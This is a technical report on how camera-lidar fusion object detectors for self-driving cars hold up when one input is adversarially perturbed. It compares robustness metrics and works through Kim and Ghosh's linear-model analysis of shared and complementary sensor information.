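# Robustness of Camera–Lidar Fusion Detectors When Only One Input Is Digitally Perturbed

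## How fusion detectors work and what it means to perturb one input

A camera–lidar fusion detector is a neural network that takes a camera image and a lidar point cloud of the same scene and outputs boxes around the objects in it, mostly cars, pedestrians and cyclists. Developers of self-driving cars combine the two sensors because each measures something the other misses. They often also hope that if one sensor delivers bad data, the other will make up for it. A small body of research, most of it from 2019 to 2022, tests whether this happens. Researchers digitally alter one of a trained network's two inputs (or "sources"), either the image or the point cloud, leave the other clean, and measure how much worse the detections become.

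### What the two sensors record

A camera image is a grid of pixels, each with a value for red, green and blue. In the Waymo Open Dataset, a large public collection of driving recordings, the front camera's images are 1920 by 1280 pixels, or about 2.5 million pixels each. A lidar scanner sends out laser pulses and times their reflections. *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2019) explains that the Waymo data contain the distance for each reflection, the strength of the return and how far the pulse has stretched. Distance and direction together give a point in three dimensions. A frame of Waymo data has about 177,000 points on average, far fewer than the number of pixels in the image.

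Camera and lidar data overlap only in part. Kim and Ghosh (2019), in *On Single Source Robustness in Deep Fusion Models*, distinguish shared information, which both sources reveal about the target, from complementary information, which only one reveals. Both sources usually show that an object is present, but only the image contains colour and only the point cloud contains precise depth. The sensors also fail in different conditions. Lidar works at night, when cameras perform poorly, but it can miss objects that are plain in a photograph. *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2022) shows a black car on a rainy day that returned almost no points, next to a white car that returned a normal number. When one source fails, the other can replace only the information they share, so lidar cannot supply the colour of a traffic light if the image is lost.

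### One frame through AVOD

*Joint 3D Proposal Generation and Object Detection from View Aggregation* (Ku, Mozifian and colleagues, 2017) introduced AVOD (Aggregate View Object Detection), which several of the robustness studies attack. AVOD's code is public, and the conference version of the paper dates from 2018.

AVOD first turns the point cloud into an image-like bird's-eye-view map. It keeps the points in an area 80 metres wide and 70 metres deep in front of the car and sorts them into a grid of 800 by 700 cells, each 10 centimetres square. Each cell holds six numbers. Five are the heights of the highest points in five horizontal slices between 0 and 2.5 metres, and the sixth is the density of points, on a logarithmic scale that reaches its maximum at 15 points.

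The camera image and the map then each go through their own feature extractor, a stack of layers that replaces raw values with learned descriptions of local patterns. Both extractors have the same design: each shrinks its input eightfold and then enlarges it again. Without the enlargement, a pedestrian, who covers only about 8 by 6 cells of the map, would end up smaller than a single cell.

AVOD then generates region proposals, which are rough guesses at where objects might be. It places candidate boxes, called anchors, every half metre across the ground and discards those that contain no lidar points, leaving 80,000 to 100,000. An object with no lidar points in or near it therefore gets no anchor, even if it is clearly visible in the camera image. For each remaining anchor, the network cuts the matching patch out of the camera and lidar feature maps, resizes both patches to 3 by 3 and averages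 them element by element, with equal weight. A few further layers turn this average into an "object or background" score and a correction to the box. For car detection, the network passes the best 300 boxes to the next stage.

The second stage handles the surviving proposals in much the same way. It cuts out larger patches (7 by 7), averages them again, and passes the result to three layers that output the final box, its heading and the object's class.

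AVOD's averaging step is an obvious place for a good source to offset a bad one. If a perturbation changes the camera features by d and leaves the lidar features unchanged, averaging halves the error to d/2 in the fused features. The camera features keep their weight of one half regardless of image quality. The standard network also can't switch off a bad source, because it can't detect objects from one sensor's data alone. *On the Role of Sensor Fusion for Object Detection* (2021) describes a modified AVOD that can detect objects from a single sensor's data.

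AVOD is an old design. *Fusion is Not Enough* (2023) attacks six newer fusion models, including two versions of BEVFusion, and results on AVOD may not apply to them.

### Early fusion, late fusion and the format of the lidar input

AVOD extracts features from each source separately and then combines them, so it is a late-fusion network in this report's terminology. An early-fusion network combines the sources at its input. In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020) built one of each from YOLOv4, a detector that predicts 2D boxes on the image and has no separate proposal stage. Their early-fusion version adds two channels of lidar data to the three colour channels and feeds all five to an ordinary YOLOv4. Their late-fusion version has a complete feature extractor for each source, concatenates the two sets of features, and passes them to a shared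 final part that predicts the boxes.

The names for fusion types vary between papers. In *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection*, "early" fusion attaches image features to individual lidar points, "deep" fusion is roughly what Wang and colleagues call "late", and "late" fusion means running two separate detectors and merging their finished boxes. Using separate detectors tolerates the loss of a sensor well, since the other detector is unaffected, but the merging step is usually not differentiable, so engineers cannot easily train the whole system together.

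Networks also differ in how they receive the point cloud. AVOD uses the bird's-eye-view map. Wang and colleagues use a depth map for their YOLO networks. They project every lidar point onto the camera image, record its depth there, and fill the gaps with the value of the nearest point. A second channel records each pixel's distance to that nearest point, which gives the network some indication of whether a depth was measured or filled in. A depth map lines up with the image pixel for pixel, which makes early fusion possible. The choice of format may also affect how vulnerable the lidar input is.

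### Scores and datasets

Almost all the results below are losses of average precision (AP). To compute AP, an evaluator first decides which predicted boxes are correct, using their overlap with the true box. Overlap is the area or volume the two boxes share, divided by the total they cover together. KITTI, the older of the two main datasets, requires an overlap of 70% for cars and 50% for pedestrians and cyclists, according to cvlibs' *Object Detection Evaluation 2012* (2012). Even if the predicted box for a four-metre car is exactly the right size, placing it one metre too far forward reduces the overlap to only 3/5, or 60%, so the detection counts as wrong.

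Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of true objects that the detector finds. Accepting boxes with lower confidence usually raises recall and lowers precision. AP summarises the whole trade-off, and Sun and colleagues define it for Waymo as

AP = 100 · ∫₀¹ max{ p(r′) : r′ ≥ r } dr

where p(r) is the precision at recall r. Mean average precision (mAP) averages AP over the object classes; some papers report both on a scale from 0 to 1. An attack can lower AP by making objects disappear, by creating false ones, or by pushing boxes a little way out of place.

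KITTI has 7,481 training and 7,518 test images with matching point clouds, and its objects are classed as easy, moderate or hard by their size in the image and how much of them is hidden. cvlibs' *Object Detection Evaluation* lists separate rankings for 2D boxes in the image, 3D boxes and boxes seen from above. Scores from different rankings are not interchangeable. When AVOD came out, the best detectors exceeded 90 AP for cars in 2D, while the leader in 3D had about 70. AVOD reached 71.88 in 3D on moderate cars. In October 2019, KITTI switched from 11 recall positions to 40 in its calculation, so earlier and later scores do not match exactly.

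Waymo's dataset is larger and more varied, with 1,150 scenes of 20 seconds each, recorded by five lidars and five cameras. Attack experiments use only a small part of such data. Wang and colleagues tested on 202 Waymo frames, one from each validation scene, and on 118 frames from KITTI, so small differences between their networks should be treated with some caution.

AP can also indicate how much a network relies on each source. Ku and colleagues trained a version of AVOD without image features in the proposal stage. On moderate-difficulty objects in KITTI's validation set, AP for cars stayed at 74.1, but it fell from 39.5 to 32.6 for pedestrians and from 41.6 to 32.2 for cyclists. Cars are big enough on the bird's-eye-view map for the network to propose them from lidar alone. Robustness results for cars alone, which are common, may therefore be poor predictors of robustness for pedestrians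 and cyclists.

### How a gradient attack works

Training a network means lowering its loss, a number that measures how far its outputs are from the correct answers. The training algorithm computes a gradient, which gives the direction and rate at which the loss would change as each weight increases, and adjusts the weights to lower the loss. An attacker can instead keep the weights fixed, compute the gradient with respect to the input, and change the input to raise the loss.

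Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, do this in a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here x is the input, y the correct answer, θ the weights and L the loss. The method uses only whether increasing each input value would raise or lower the loss, and moves that value by ε in the direction that raises the loss. The perturbation budget ε is the largest change allowed to any value.

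Such small changes matter because their effects add up. If a unit sums n inputs, each multiplied by a weight of average size m, then moving every input by ε in the worst direction moves the sum by ε·m·n. An image has millions of values, so the total can be large even when nobody could see the change. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out, so good performance under random noise is weak evidence of resistance to an attack. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a classifier of handwritten digits on randomly perturbed images, and it still misclassified 86.2% of the attacked digits, against 89.4% for a network without that training.

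The one-step method is quick and fairly crude. Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, use, repeats it with smaller steps of size α:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

After each step, the projection Π moves any value more than ε from the original back to the limit, and the attacker computes a new gradient and steps again. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) notes that repeated, clipped steps had given better attacks than a single step. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around the same image and reached very similar losses, which led them to conjecture that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Their evidence comes from small image classifiers. The conjecture is a reasonable working assumption for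 a detector that combines pixels with laser points, but a failed PGD attack does not prove such a detector safe.

With two sources, the attacker looks for the changes δ₁ to the image and δ₂ to the point cloud that maximise

L( f(x₁ + δ₁·m₁, x₂ + δ₂·m₂; θ), y ), with ‖δ₁‖ ≤ ε and ‖δ₂‖ ≤ γ

This is Wang and colleagues' formulation, written out for a camera and a lidar. A single-source attack fixes one of the δ at zero, while a joint attack uses both. The masks m₁ and m₂ can confine the change to part of the input. The budgets have different units, pixel values for ε and metres for γ, with no fixed conversion between them. In their adversarial training on Waymo, Wang and colleagues allowed each colour value to change by 2 and each lidar point to shift by up to 0.3 metres along each axis. Because they move the lidar points directly, they have to rebuild the depth map after every change, using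 a nearest-neighbour search that lets the gradient pass through.

Computing these gradients requires white-box access, meaning knowledge of the network's design and weights. A black-box attacker lacks the weights but can try a transfer attack, crafting the perturbation on a similar network in the hope that it also works on the target.

### What a digital perturbation assumes

Everything above assumes that the attacker can change individual values in one of the network's inputs after the sensor records the data and before the network processes them. Someone with that much access to a car could also do cruder things, such as blanking the whole image, so digital attacks are probably more useful for measuring the network's robustness than for predicting what an intruder would do.

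A digital attack leaves out most of what makes a physical attack hard. A sticker on a car has to work from different angles and distances, in changing light and weather, and after the camera's own processing. A lidar scanner fires its beams in particular directions, so interference with a return most naturally changes the distance along the beam, whereas a digital attack can shift a point in any direction. An object placed on the road will often show up in both sensors, so the attack no longer affects only one input. Wang and colleagues approximate physical attacks by restricting the perturbation to the inside of cars' bounding boxes, which makes its location more realistic, but the change is still digital.

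A network that withstood every digital perturbation within a budget would also withstand any physical perturbation of that size. But failing a digital test doesn't show that a network would fail in the physical world, because no real scene may be able to produce the input that caused the failure. Real faults can also be far larger than any budget in these studies. Mud on a lens, for example, hides part of the image completely.

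Kim and Ghosh describe the usual intuition that when one sensor is wrong, shared information lets another partially compensate. Information theory gives this some support, since two sources together always contain at least as much information about the target as either one alone. But a trained network may use only some of that information, and ordinary training on clean data doesn't teach it which source to discount. Park, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Sensor Adversarial Traits*, challenge the popular belief that extra sensors protect a model, and *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* (2022) likewise concludes that models with several inputs are not inherently robust to an attack on one.

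Researchers disagree partly because they hold fusion to different standards. *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* uses the stricter one. It requires a fusion network with one sensor down to do no worse than a network that uses only the intact sensor, since otherwise two separate detectors with merged outputs would be the better design. Wang and colleagues require only that a fusion network under attack on its camera beat a camera-only network under the same attack, and a detector can easily meet this standard while failing the first.

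## Definitions of single-source robustness and what a linear model shows

Both of those standards compare a fusion network with some other detector. Researchers also define robustness for a single network, usually through its loss when one source is perturbed. Their definitions differ in what determines the perturbation, how they limit its size, and whether they combine the results for each source into a single number. Kim and Ghosh also solved a linear model by hand, which helps explain how a network can be perfect on clean data and still fail badly when one source is corrupted.

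### The worst loss over the sources

Kim and Ghosh call their measure the MaxSSN loss, for "maximum single source noise". For a model f with n sources, a correct answer y, a loss L and noise eᵢ for source i, it is

MaxSSN(f) = maxᵢ L( y, f(x₁, …, xᵢ + eᵢ, …, xₙ) )

The MaxSSN loss of a camera–lidar detector is the larger of two losses, one measured with noise added only to the image and the other with noise added only to the point cloud. The noise comes from a fixed random distribution and is not tuned to the network.

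Kim and Ghosh take the maximum loss because they want robustness to be balanced across the sensors. A detector that copes with camera noise but fails under any lidar fault is untrustworthy as a whole. An average would hide this weakness. Losses of 1 and 9 have the same average as losses of 5 and 5, but their maxima are 9 and 5.

The adversarial version replaces the random noise with the most damaging change in some allowed set Sᵢ:

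AdvMaxSSN(f) = maxᵢ max L( y, f(xᵢ + ηᵢ, x₋ᵢ) ), with the inner maximum over all ηᵢ in Sᵢ

Here x₋ᵢ stands for all the other sources, which stay clean. The inner maximum finds the worst change to one source, and the outer maximum finds the worst source.

*Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* keeps the inner maximum and drops the outer one. Its "single-source adversarial performance" for source i is

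E[ max L( f(xᵢ + δ, x₋ᵢ), y ) ], with the maximum over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where E is the average over the data. Despite the name, this is a loss, so higher values are worse. A network with three inputs has three such values, and subtracting the loss on clean data from each gives the network's sensitivity to that input. Reporting one value per source takes more space but shows where the weakness lies. Recent work still does it: Zhou (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, tested five camera–radar fusion algorithms under attack and found a clear asymmetry between the sensors, with even moderate camera perturbations doing severe damage. A single maximum would give the size of that damage but not its origin.

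MaxSSN is also ambiguous in a way that matters when comparing results. Kim and Ghosh leave L general, but in their linear analysis it is already an average over the data, so the maximum is taken once and the same source is attacked in every frame. If L is instead the loss on a single frame, the maximum is taken before averaging, and the attacked source can differ between frames. Suppose that attacking the camera gives a loss of 10 on one frame and 0 on another, while attacking the lidar gives 0 and 10. Each source has an average loss of 5, so MaxSSN is 5 under the first reading. Under the second it is 10, because the attacker can switch sources between frames. Scores such as AP can only be computed over a whole dataset, so published results nearly always correspond to the weaker attacker, who must stay with one source.

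### Attacked sets, masks and budgets

Wang and colleagues generalize the two-sensor attack above to n sensors, any set of which can be attacked. Each attacked sensor i has its own perturbation δᵢ, budget εᵢ and mask mᵢ, and every other sensor has δᵢ = 0. AdvMaxSSN is the highest loss found by attacking each sensor alone, without a mask.

Under this formulation, the strongest joint attack does at least as much damage as the strongest single-source attack at equal budgets, because a joint attack can leave one input unchanged. Similarly, confining the change to part of the input cannot make the strongest attack more damaging. Both statements apply to the true maximum, which PGD only approximates, so a measured joint attack could be weaker than a measured single-source attack if PGD fails to find a strong enough joint attack.

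A more serious complication is that the camera budget ε and the lidar budget γ have no common unit, so any definition based on the worst source depends on how the researcher pairs them. Suppose a network's loss rises by 1 for each unit of change in pixel values and by 20 for each metre of shift in the point cloud. With ε = 2 and γ = 0.3, the camera attack raises the loss by 2 and the lidar attack raises it by 6, so lidar is the worst source. With ε = 8 and the same γ, the camera attack raises the loss by 8 and the camera becomes the worst source, although the network hasn't changed.

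Kim and Ghosh acknowledge that setting equal noise levels for pixels and 3D points is difficult, but argue that the goal of balancing the two degradations doesn't depend on the type or level of noise. This is true of the goal, but the network that best meets it at one pair of noise levels may be unbalanced at another. *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* gives every source the same limit on KITTI, a change of 16/256, by feeding them all to the network as images or depth maps. However, the same numerical change in brightness and in a depth map still corresponds to different changes in the scene.

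Later work proves robustness instead of searching for attacks. *MMCert* (2024) makes predictions on many random subsamples of the inputs, combines the predictions, and derives a guarantee that holds against every attack within set limits. Each source has its own limits, as in Wang and colleagues' formulation, but they restrict how many elements the attacker may modify, add or delete rather than how far each value may move. The guarantee gives a lower bound on performance under attack, whereas a PGD result gives an upper bound because a better attack might exist. Neither bound can be converted into the other without further assumptions.

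### The scores that experiments report

Attackers need a loss they can differentiate, but most experiments report AP, which doesn't always fall when the loss rises. Wang and colleagues' attacks raise the regression loss, which measures errors in the position and size of boxes. A small shift in a predicted box raises this loss but leaves AP unchanged unless the overlap with the true box falls below the required level.

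Kim and Ghosh summarise AP under single-source noise in two numbers. They corrupt one source throughout the test set, compute AP, and repeat for each source. minAP is the lowest of these scores, and maxDiffAP is the largest difference between any two. If a detector scores 60 with a noisy image and 40 with a noisy point cloud, its minAP is 40 and its maxDiffAP is 20.

minAP gives no indication of which source is responsible. It also leaves out the starting point: a minAP of 40 is a small loss for a detector that scores 45 on clean data and a disaster for one that scores 90. maxDiffAP, for its part, measures balance without regard to quality. A detector that scores 70 under either fault has a maxDiffAP of 0, and so does one that scores 5 under either fault. The two numbers work best together. With two sources, adding them gives the better of the two scores, although the reader still can't tell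 which sensor it belongs to. With three sources, the middle score is missing as well.

Park and colleagues use an attack success rate instead. For attacks that make objects disappear, the rate is the share of objects detected in the clean data that the detector misses after the attack. For spoofing attacks, it is the share of attempts that make the detector report a nonexistent object.

A success rate for disappearance leaves out the objects the detector missed before the attack, which can reverse a ranking of detectors. Suppose there are 100 cars. Detector A finds 90 and loses 45 of them under attack, while detector B finds 50 and loses 20. The success rate is 50% against A and 40% against B, yet A still finds 45 cars under attack and B only 30. The rate also doesn't count false alarms or boxes that move without disappearing.

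The success rate also doesn't account for the size of the perturbation. This matters for Park and colleagues' results because they don't cap the change to the image. Instead, they add a penalty for its size to the attack's objective and tune the penalty's weight by binary search. For vehicles, their disappearance and spoofing attacks succeeded at similar rates, 94% and 89%, but the median distortion per pixel was more than four times as large for spoofing (over 1.3) as for disappearance (about 0.28).

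### A linear model with one shared feature

Kim and Ghosh use a small regression problem to show that ordinary training doesn't guarantee single-source robustness under any of these definitions. The target y depends on three groups of hidden features:

y = β₁ᵀz₁ + β₂ᵀz₂ + β₃ᵀz₃

Source 1 contains z₁, source 2 contains z₂, and both share z₃. The features z₁ and z₂ are complementary, like a camera's colour and a lidar's depth. The weights β give the importance of each feature.

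The fusion model places the two sources side by side and learns a weight for every entry. Because z₃ appears twice, it receives two weights, g₁ for the copy in source 1 and g₂ for the copy in source 2:

f(x₁, x₂) = (β₁ᵀz₁ + g₁ᵀz₃) + (β₂ᵀz₂ + g₂ᵀz₃), with g₁ + g₂ = β₃

On clean data the two copies are identical, so only the sum of their weights affects the predictions. The predictions are exact however the model divides that sum, even if one copy gets all of it, so accuracy on clean data can't show whether the split is robust.

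Statisticians call this redundancy multicollinearity and often drop one of the copies. Kim and Ghosh keep both because the second copy makes robustness possible here.

Now suppose that noise reaches only source 1, adding e₁ to z₁ and e₃ to its copy of z₃. The correct parts cancel, and the remaining error is β₁ᵀe₁ + g₁ᵀe₃ (apart from its sign, which disappears on squaring). Kim and Ghosh assume that all noise values have mean zero and variance σ² and are uncorrelated. The cross term then averages to zero, and the expected squared errors are

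noise on source 1: σ²(‖β₁‖² + ‖g₁‖²)

noise on source 2: σ²(‖β₂‖² + ‖g₂‖²)

The MaxSSN loss is the larger of the two losses. The weights β₁ and β₂ must stay fixed for the model to be exact on clean data, so only changing the split can lower the MaxSSN loss.

### The best split

For any given length of g₁, the remainder g₂ = β₃ − g₁ is shortest when g₁ points in the same direction as β₃. The best split therefore has the form g₁ = tβ₃ and g₂ = (1 − t)β₃, with t between 0 and 1. Write B₁, B₂ and B₃ for the squared lengths ‖β₁‖², ‖β₂‖² and ‖β₃‖², and leave out the common factor σ² for a moment. As t goes from 0 to 1, the loss from noise on source 1 rises from B₁ to B₁ + B₃, while the loss from noise on source 2 falls from B₂ + B₃ to B₂. If the two curves cross, their maximum is lowest at the crossing point, where

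B₁ + t²B₃ = B₂ + (1 − t)²B₃, which gives t = ½(1 + (B₂ − B₁)/B₃)

If they don't cross, one source is worse at every split, and the best the model can do is take all the shared weight away from it. This gives the three cases of Kim and Ghosh's result:

| Condition | Best g₁ | Best g₂ | MaxSSN loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| B₁ + B₃ ≤ B₂ | β₃ | 0 | σ²B₂ |
| B₂ + B₃ ≤ B₁ | 0 | β₃ | σ²B₁ |
| Otherwise | ½(1 + (B₂ − B₁)/B₃)β₃ | ½(1 − (B₂ − B₁)/B₃)β₃ | σ²( (B₁ + B₂)/2 + B₃/4 + (B₂ − B₁)²/(4B₃) ) |

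The main text of Kim and Ghosh's paper omits the factor β₃ from the two weights in the last row. The proof in their appendix correctly includes it. Without this factor, g₁ and g₂ would add up to 1 instead of β₃, and the model would be wrong even on clean data.

A common alternative is to treat all the inputs as one source and add noise to everything at once. The expected loss is then σ²(B₁ + B₂ + ‖g₁‖² + ‖g₂‖²), which is lowest when g₁ = g₂ = β₃/2. This split is even regardless of whether one source already carries more complementary information and so causes more error when it fails. It minimises the MaxSSN loss only if B₁ = B₂. Kim and Ghosh prove that the even split's MaxSSN loss exceeds the optimum by at least σ²|B₂ − B₁|/4 in the crossing-point case and by at least σ²B₃/4 in the other two cases.

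### A worked example

For example, if each feature is a single number, with β₁ = 1, β₂ = 2, β₃ = 3 and noise of variance 1, then B₁ = 1, B₂ = 4 and B₃ = 9. The curves cross, and t = ½(1 + 3/9) = 2/3, so the best split puts 2 on source 1 and 1 on source 2. These numbers are illustrative and don't come from the paper.

| Split g₁ / g₂ | Clean loss | Noise on source 1 | Noise on source 2 | MaxSSN loss | Noise on both |
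|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 / 0 | 0 | 10 | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| 2 / 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 1.5 / 1.5 | 0 | 3.25 | 6.25 | 6.25 | 9.5 |
| 0.3 / 2.7 | 0 | 1.09 | 11.29 | 11.29 | 12.38 |
| 0 / 3 | 0 | 1 | 13 | 13 | 14 |

All five models are perfect on clean data, but their MaxSSN losses range from 5 to 13. Training with noise on both sources selects the even split, whose MaxSSN loss of 6.25 is 25% above the optimum. The model with the best MaxSSN loss does slightly worse when both sources are noisy, with a loss of 10 compared with 9.5. The choice between these two training methods therefore depends on whether noise is more likely to affect one source or both.

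The 0.3/2.7 split is close to the situation Kim and Ghosh use as motivation, in which the model takes almost all its shared information from one source. Perturbing that source is then dangerous, while perturbing the other is nearly harmless. A test that perturbed only source 1 would give a loss of 1.09 and make the model look very robust.

Kim and Ghosh note that the standard least-squares solution, which uses a pseudo-inverse to pick the smallest weights that fit the data, gives an even split in this example. But that result depends on the units. If source 2 records the shared feature on a scale three times as large, the smallest weights that fit are 0.3 on source 1's copy and 0.9 on source 2's. The second weight multiplies a number three times as large, so source 2 contributes 2.7 of the 3, and the split is lopsided again. If the noise on that copy is also three times as large, the MaxSSN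 loss is 11.29. Camera and lidar data have no common unit, so there is no natural scale that would make the split even by default.

### The floor set by complementary information

Under any split, the MaxSSN loss is at least σ² times the larger of B₁ and B₂. Noise on source 2 always reaches the prediction through z₂, because the model needs z₂ to predict exactly and only source 2 contains it. In the worked example this lower bound is 4, and the best split comes within 1 of it. If β₂ were 4 instead of 2, the bound would be 16. The best model would then take all its shared information from source 1, and noise on source 2 would still produce a loss of 16.

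Redundancy can reduce only the part of the loss above the floor, but that part can be large. If only source 2 contained z₃, the split would have to be 0/3 and the loss would be 13. With a second copy of z₃ in source 1, the model can reduce the loss to 5.

For detection, the floor suggests that robustness depends on the task as well as the network. A detector needs accurate depth to place a 3D box, and in Kim and Ghosh's illustration only the lidar provides depth. Errors in the lidar depth will then displace the box, however well the detector balances its evidence that a car is present. Drawing a 2D box on the image depends much less on depth, so the same lidar noise may do less harm.

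The floor also depends on the model making no errors on clean data, so a model that gives up some clean accuracy can go below it. Suppose z₂ has mean zero and variance 1, and the model halves its weight on z₂ from 2 to 1. Its expected squared error on clean data rises from 0 to 1. But under noise on source 2, the z₂ part of the loss falls from 4 to 2, of which 1 comes from the missing weight and 1 from the noise. Kim and Ghosh exclude such trades from their analysis because they want to preserve performance on clean data. Deep networks trained for robustness may still lose clean accuracy in this way, so a gain in robustness is hard to interpret without the clean score.

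### The same model under attack

The appendix of Kim and Ghosh's paper replaces the random noise with an attack on logistic regression, a linear model that predicts one of two classes, y = 1 or y = −1, from the sign of f. Its loss is log(1 + exp(−y·f)), which falls as the margin y·f grows. The sources and the two weights on z₃ are as before. The attacker can change every coordinate of the attacked source by up to ε, which is the same for both sources.

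The strongest attack shifts each coordinate by ε in the direction opposite to the sign of its weight times the class label. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that the fast gradient sign method finds exactly this shift for logistic regression but only approximates the strongest attack for deep networks. When they attacked a logistic regression model that separates handwritten 3s from 7s, its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25, with pixel values ranging from 0 to 1.

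The attack lowers the margin by ε times the sum of the absolute weights on the attacked source. Since the loss rises whenever the margin falls, the best split solves

minimise max{ ‖β₁‖₁ + ‖g₁‖₁, ‖β₂‖₁ + ‖g₂‖₁ }, with g₁ + g₂ = β₃

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. The problem has the same form as before, with absolute values in place of squares. If one source's complementary weight exceeds the other's by at least ‖β₃‖₁, the model should take all its shared information from the weaker source. Otherwise it should make the two terms equal, and each is then ½(‖β₁‖₁ + ‖β₂‖₁ + ‖β₃‖₁).

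Kim and Ghosh describe the solution in the balanced case as g₁ = α⊙β₃, where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry and each entry of α can be anything between 0 and 1. This is too permissive, because their proof also requires the two terms to be equal. Many choices of α satisfy this requirement if z₃ has several entries, but only one does if z₃ is a single number. For the numbers above, it is α = 2/3, which again gives the 2/1 split. The match with the random-noise case is a coincidence, since with β₃ = 4 the best split would be 2.375/1.625 against random noise and 2.5/1.5 against the attack.

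Surprisingly, Kim and Ghosh conclude that when the complementary weights are balanced in this sense, training against attacks on both sources at once protects against single-source attacks just as well as training against them directly. The following check is this report's own and uses the same numbers as before. The difference between the complementary weights is 1, well below the shared weight of 3, so the balanced case applies. The table shows how much each attack lowers the margin.

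| Split g₁ / g₂ | Attack on source 1 | Attack on source 2 | Worst single-source attack | Joint attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 / 0 | 4ε | 2ε | 4ε | 6ε |
| 2 / 1 | 3ε | 3ε | 3ε | 6ε |
| 1.5 / 1.5 | 2.5ε | 3.5ε | 3.5ε | 6ε |
| 0.3 / 2.7 | 1.3ε | 4.7ε | 4.7ε | 6ε |
| 0 / 3 | 1ε | 5ε | 5ε | 6ε |

The joint attack shifts the output by 6ε for every split from 0/3 to 3/0, because the two shared weights add up to 3, so joint training does not favour any of these models. It might arrive at the 2/1 split, where the worst single-source attack shifts the output by 3ε, or at 0/3, where the shift is 5ε. The equality that Kim and Ghosh state therefore holds only if training happens to reach the right one of these tied models. A small additional penalty on the squared weights, which is common in practice, would break the tie in favour of the even split, where the worst single-source shift is 3.5ε.

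The same reasoning undermines the distinction between the balanced and unbalanced cases. Suppose β₂ is 5 instead of 2, which makes the model unbalanced. The best defence against single-source attacks is now 3/0, which limits the shift in the output to 5ε. This split also ties with 0/3 for best under the joint attack, but under 0/3 a single-source attack can shift the output by 8ε. In both the balanced and unbalanced cases, joint training allows the best single-source solution but doesn't select it.

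Wang and colleagues credit Kim and Ghosh with proposing joint training as a remedy for single-source random noise, then test joint adversarial training on detectors. But the linear analysis of random noise favors training on the MaxSSN loss, which gives 5, over joint training, which gives 6.25. Only the logistic analysis supports joint training, and that support depends on how the tie is broken.

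### What changes in a deep network

The linear model has a fixed weight for each source, so an error in a source always changes the output in proportion to the error's size. A deep network need not behave this way. It could, for instance, ignore a camera reading that was inconsistent with the lidar. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that networks are vulnerable largely because they behave too linearly, but also that a network with a hidden layer can represent functions that resist small perturbations, whereas a linear model can't stay constant around each training example and still give different answers for different examples. Training may not find a resistant function, however, and Goodfellow and colleagues note that standard training doesn't require one.

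Non-linearity can also reduce robustness, because one source may affect how the network processes another. The linear model has no such interaction. *Do More Modalities Always Help?* (2026) measured how much performance several types of multimodal network lose when the image is missing. Networks with more explicit interaction between the inputs, such as cross-attention, generally lost more than those that combine inputs more loosely, for example by gating or averaging. A subtly perturbed image could have a different effect from a missing one, however.

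The linear model also assumes that both sources contain the same z₃. Real sensors measure it imperfectly, so clean data favour a particular split, though not necessarily a safe one. Suppose that in normal operation source 1 measures the shared feature with an error variance of 0.09 and source 2 with 0.01. Among splits that add up to 3, weighting each copy in inverse proportion to its variance gives the smallest error on clean data, at 0.3/2.7. The shared feature then adds 0.081 to the clean loss, compared with 0.37 at the 2/1 split. Training for accuracy would therefore push the model to rely on the better sensor, with a MaxSSN loss of about 11 when about 5 was possible. This seems a more plausible cause of a fragile detector than an unlucky choice among equally good splits. In a real network, as Kim and Ghosh acknowledge, it is hard to know which parts of an input or its features are shared.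 They therefore couldn't simply adjust g₁ and g₂ in AVOD, and instead built training algorithms around the MaxSSN loss.

The features z₁, z₂ and z₃ are fixed in the linear model, while a deep network learns its own. Training can therefore also improve robustness by changing what each feature extractor produces, not just how the network combines the results. Kim and Ghosh offer this flexibility as one reason why a simpler training method, which doesn't compute the maximum, worked fairly well in their experiments. But learned features can also be poor. *On Uni-Modal Feature Learning in Supervised Multi-Modal Learning* (2023) describes "modality laziness", in which late-fusion networks learn worse features for each source than they should.

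*Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles* (2026) reports an extreme example from an artificial image-classification task with three inputs. When one input had 96% of the data, a network trained on that input alone reached 74.3% accuracy, but the corresponding part of a late-fusion network reached only 5.2%. This apparently happened because the fusion network fitted its training data perfectly before any of its feature extractors had learned to tell the classes apart. If something similar happens in a detector, the network may never have learned to extract the shared information from the intact source, in which case no choice of g₁ and g₂ would help.

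Yang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying and Enhancing Multi-modal Robustness with Modality Preference*, extend the theory to learned features. They study classifiers in which each source has its own deep feature extractor and a linear layer combines the results. For the correct class and its closest rival, they define three quantities for each source m:

- ζₘ, the margin, which is the distance of the source's features from the boundary between the two classes according to that source alone;
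- cₘ, the integration factor, which is the weight the final layer gives to that margin;
- τₘ, a Lipschitz constant, which is the most the margin can change per unit of change in the input.

If an attacker perturbs only source 1, the smallest change that can bring the two classes level satisfies

‖δ₁‖₂ ≥ (c₁ζ₁ + c₂ζ₂ + b) / (c₁τ₁)

where b is a constant that depends only on the two classes. For an attack on source 2, the numerator is the same and the denominator is c₂τ₂. The numerator is the network's overall lead for the correct class, to which both sources contribute. A clean source therefore does help, by increasing the lead that the attacker must overcome. But the guaranteed resistance is lowest for the source with the largest product cₘτₘ, meaning one that the network both relies on heavily and processes in a sensitive way.

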